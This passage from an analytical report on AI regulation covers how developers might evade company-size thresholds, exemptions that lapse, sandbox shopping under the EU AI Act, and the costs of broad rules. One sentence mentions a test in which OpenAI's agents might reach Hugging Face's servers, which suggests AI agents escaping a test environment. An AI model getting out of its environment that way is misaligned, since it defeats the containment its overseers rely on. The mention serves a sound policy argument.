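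Critics of company-level rules say that a developer could divide its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already look at who controls each company, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. Checking who controls a company would catch shell companies but not independent partners. The $10 billion test for debit-card fees counts a bank's affiliates, yet technology firms still earn the higher fees by working with small banks that they don't own. A large AI developer could similarly pay a small independent laboratory to do work it wanted to keep outside the rules. This should be harder than issuing a debit card, though, because the laboratory would need a great many chips.

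Bommasani and colleagues warn against generic company-level tests because small firms can build influential models, as DeepSeek did, while a headcount test would cover large companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. Counting only AI spending would exclude those large companies but still miss small firms with influential models. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread to many small developers, rules for large companies would be necessary but not sufficient, and they say they have no very good answer for what those rules would miss.

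Company-level rules in American finance have long made many banks safer, but they have also pushed a lot of lending elsewhere. The United States may soon try a version for AI. An article in Lawfare says that the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body under government supervision, and proposes that the organisation's rules bind all frontier developers.

### Exemptions that lapse

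A conditional exemption ends when the firm does something the exemption was not meant for, such as selling the product. This makes moving into the exemption less attractive, because a firm that relabels its work as research has to give up the sales. The EU AI Act, for example, excludes work done before release, but the exclusion does not cover real-world testing.

How well such conditions work depends on who enforces them. American judges enforced the limits of the patent exemption for experimental use, but limits on "research" whaling were much harder to enforce against Japan. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic hunt did not qualify as research. Japan then started a new research programme, and in 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission and openly resumed commercial hunting in its own waters.

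Arnold and Bernardo list the choices a drafter of an exemption has to make. The company itself, an outside certifier or a regulator could decide whether the company meets the conditions. The exemption could be temporary or permanent, and it could apply automatically or only after a review. For open-source models, they suggest a general exemption that lawmakers could narrow if someone showed that these models materially increased a specific risk and that milder restrictions would not be enough. Yew and colleagues recommend that technical standards spell out what a developer must publish to qualify as open-source, so that weights alone would not count if hardly anyone could run them.

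A condition on an exemption can take effect too late. An exemption that lapsed only when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's servers would have protected nobody. Tests like that one would need a condition that applies earlier, such as a requirement that they run on computers with no route to the internet.

Research can also end up in products. Yew and colleagues describe datasets collected for research that companies later used commercially. A rule could require anyone who puts a research model or dataset into a product to document it as if they had built it for sale. This would be expensive for a university spin-off, which would have to reconstruct records its founders were never asked to keep.

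### Shopping among sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Britain's financial regulator opened the first one in 2016, borrowing the idea from clinical trials. The EU AI Act requires member states to set up AI sandboxes, and the AI Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

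Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which companies apply to whichever country's sandbox has a reputation for being easy. National authorities have applied the EU's data-protection law unevenly, and Ahern expects similar differences among sandboxes.

Companies seem to gain little from shopping among AI sandboxes, because a sandbox mostly can't relax the law or certify a product. A company leaves with a report on what it tested, and the bodies that later assess the product must take that report "positively into account". Companies may also prefer not to show their trade secrets to a regulator who deals with their competitors.

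The Commission is supposed to give sandbox participation the same legal effects throughout the Union, which could increase the reward for choosing a lenient regulator. Companies would not have to repeat the process in each country, but a report from the most lenient regulator would count as much as one from the strictest. The regulators' standards therefore need to be fairly equal.

The EU has started to address shopping between national sandboxes. The Omnibus lets the Commission's AI Office run an EU-level sandbox, and on 4 December 2026 the member states announced non-binding common principles for sandboxes of all kinds, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, nevertheless sees the Commission's proposal for these principles as a quiet attempt to simplify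 regulation from the bottom up. If a country attracted many more foreign applicants than its market would explain and rejected unusually few of them, that would be evidence of shopping.

### What exemptions protect

Every technique for closing a gap puts duties on someone who did not have them before, and the burden is heaviest for small developers. The highest estimate of the cost of bringing an AI system into line with the EU Act is €400,000, which would be 20 percent of a start-up's €2 million budget but 0.04 percent of a €1 billion budget. Without an exemption, a safety rule can protect the largest companies from competition.

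Most experiments never become products, so if researchers had to document each one from the start, most of that documentation would cover work that goes no further. Some safety research also requires building models that behave badly, which a rule written for products might forbid.

Open models bring benefits that their developers don't capture. Anyone can examine them or adapt them to a neglected language, and a hospital can run them on its own computers without sending patient records elsewhere. Arnold and Bernardo wrote in April 2025 that open-source systems were "clearly net-positive according to any reasonable cost-benefit calculus", though they acknowledged that this could change. Open models have become much more capable since then, which strengthens both the case for having them and the case for reviewing the exemption regularly.

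Regulators' time is limited too. State auditors found New York City's enforcement of its hiring law already ineffective, and if the law covered every employer that uses any software, the same staff would have to check far more firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that broad rules can draw officials away from the most dangerous systems. Broad rules in a smaller country may also have little effect on total risk. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, warns that overly strict and broad rules could deny British people the benefits of AI without significantly reducing global risks.

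The evidence that broad coverage has already discouraged useful work is weaker than these arguments. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the EU for overregulating high-risk systems and calls the Omnibus changes more cosmetic than real, but most duties on those systems don't apply until December 2027 or later, so the criticism is mainly a forecast. The Texas bill never became law. Ahern cites studies that found more venture investment in financial technology where regulators had opened a sandbox, which suggests that legal uncertainty puts investors off. But the studies show only a correlation, and countries may open sandboxes when the industry is already growing.

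A few losses are concrete, such as the exclusion of European start-ups under Llama 4's licence, although privacy law may have contributed more to that than the AI Act. One employer's decision to stop using automated hiring tools for New York jobs is a loss only if the tools were better than the recruiters who replaced them.

Projects that rules deter are at least as hard to count as migration, because a project that nobody starts leaves no record. The delay to the EU's high-risk duties offers one way to look for this effect. Researchers could count new AI products for hiring and education in Europe before and after December 2027, and compare the change with that for products the duties don't cover.
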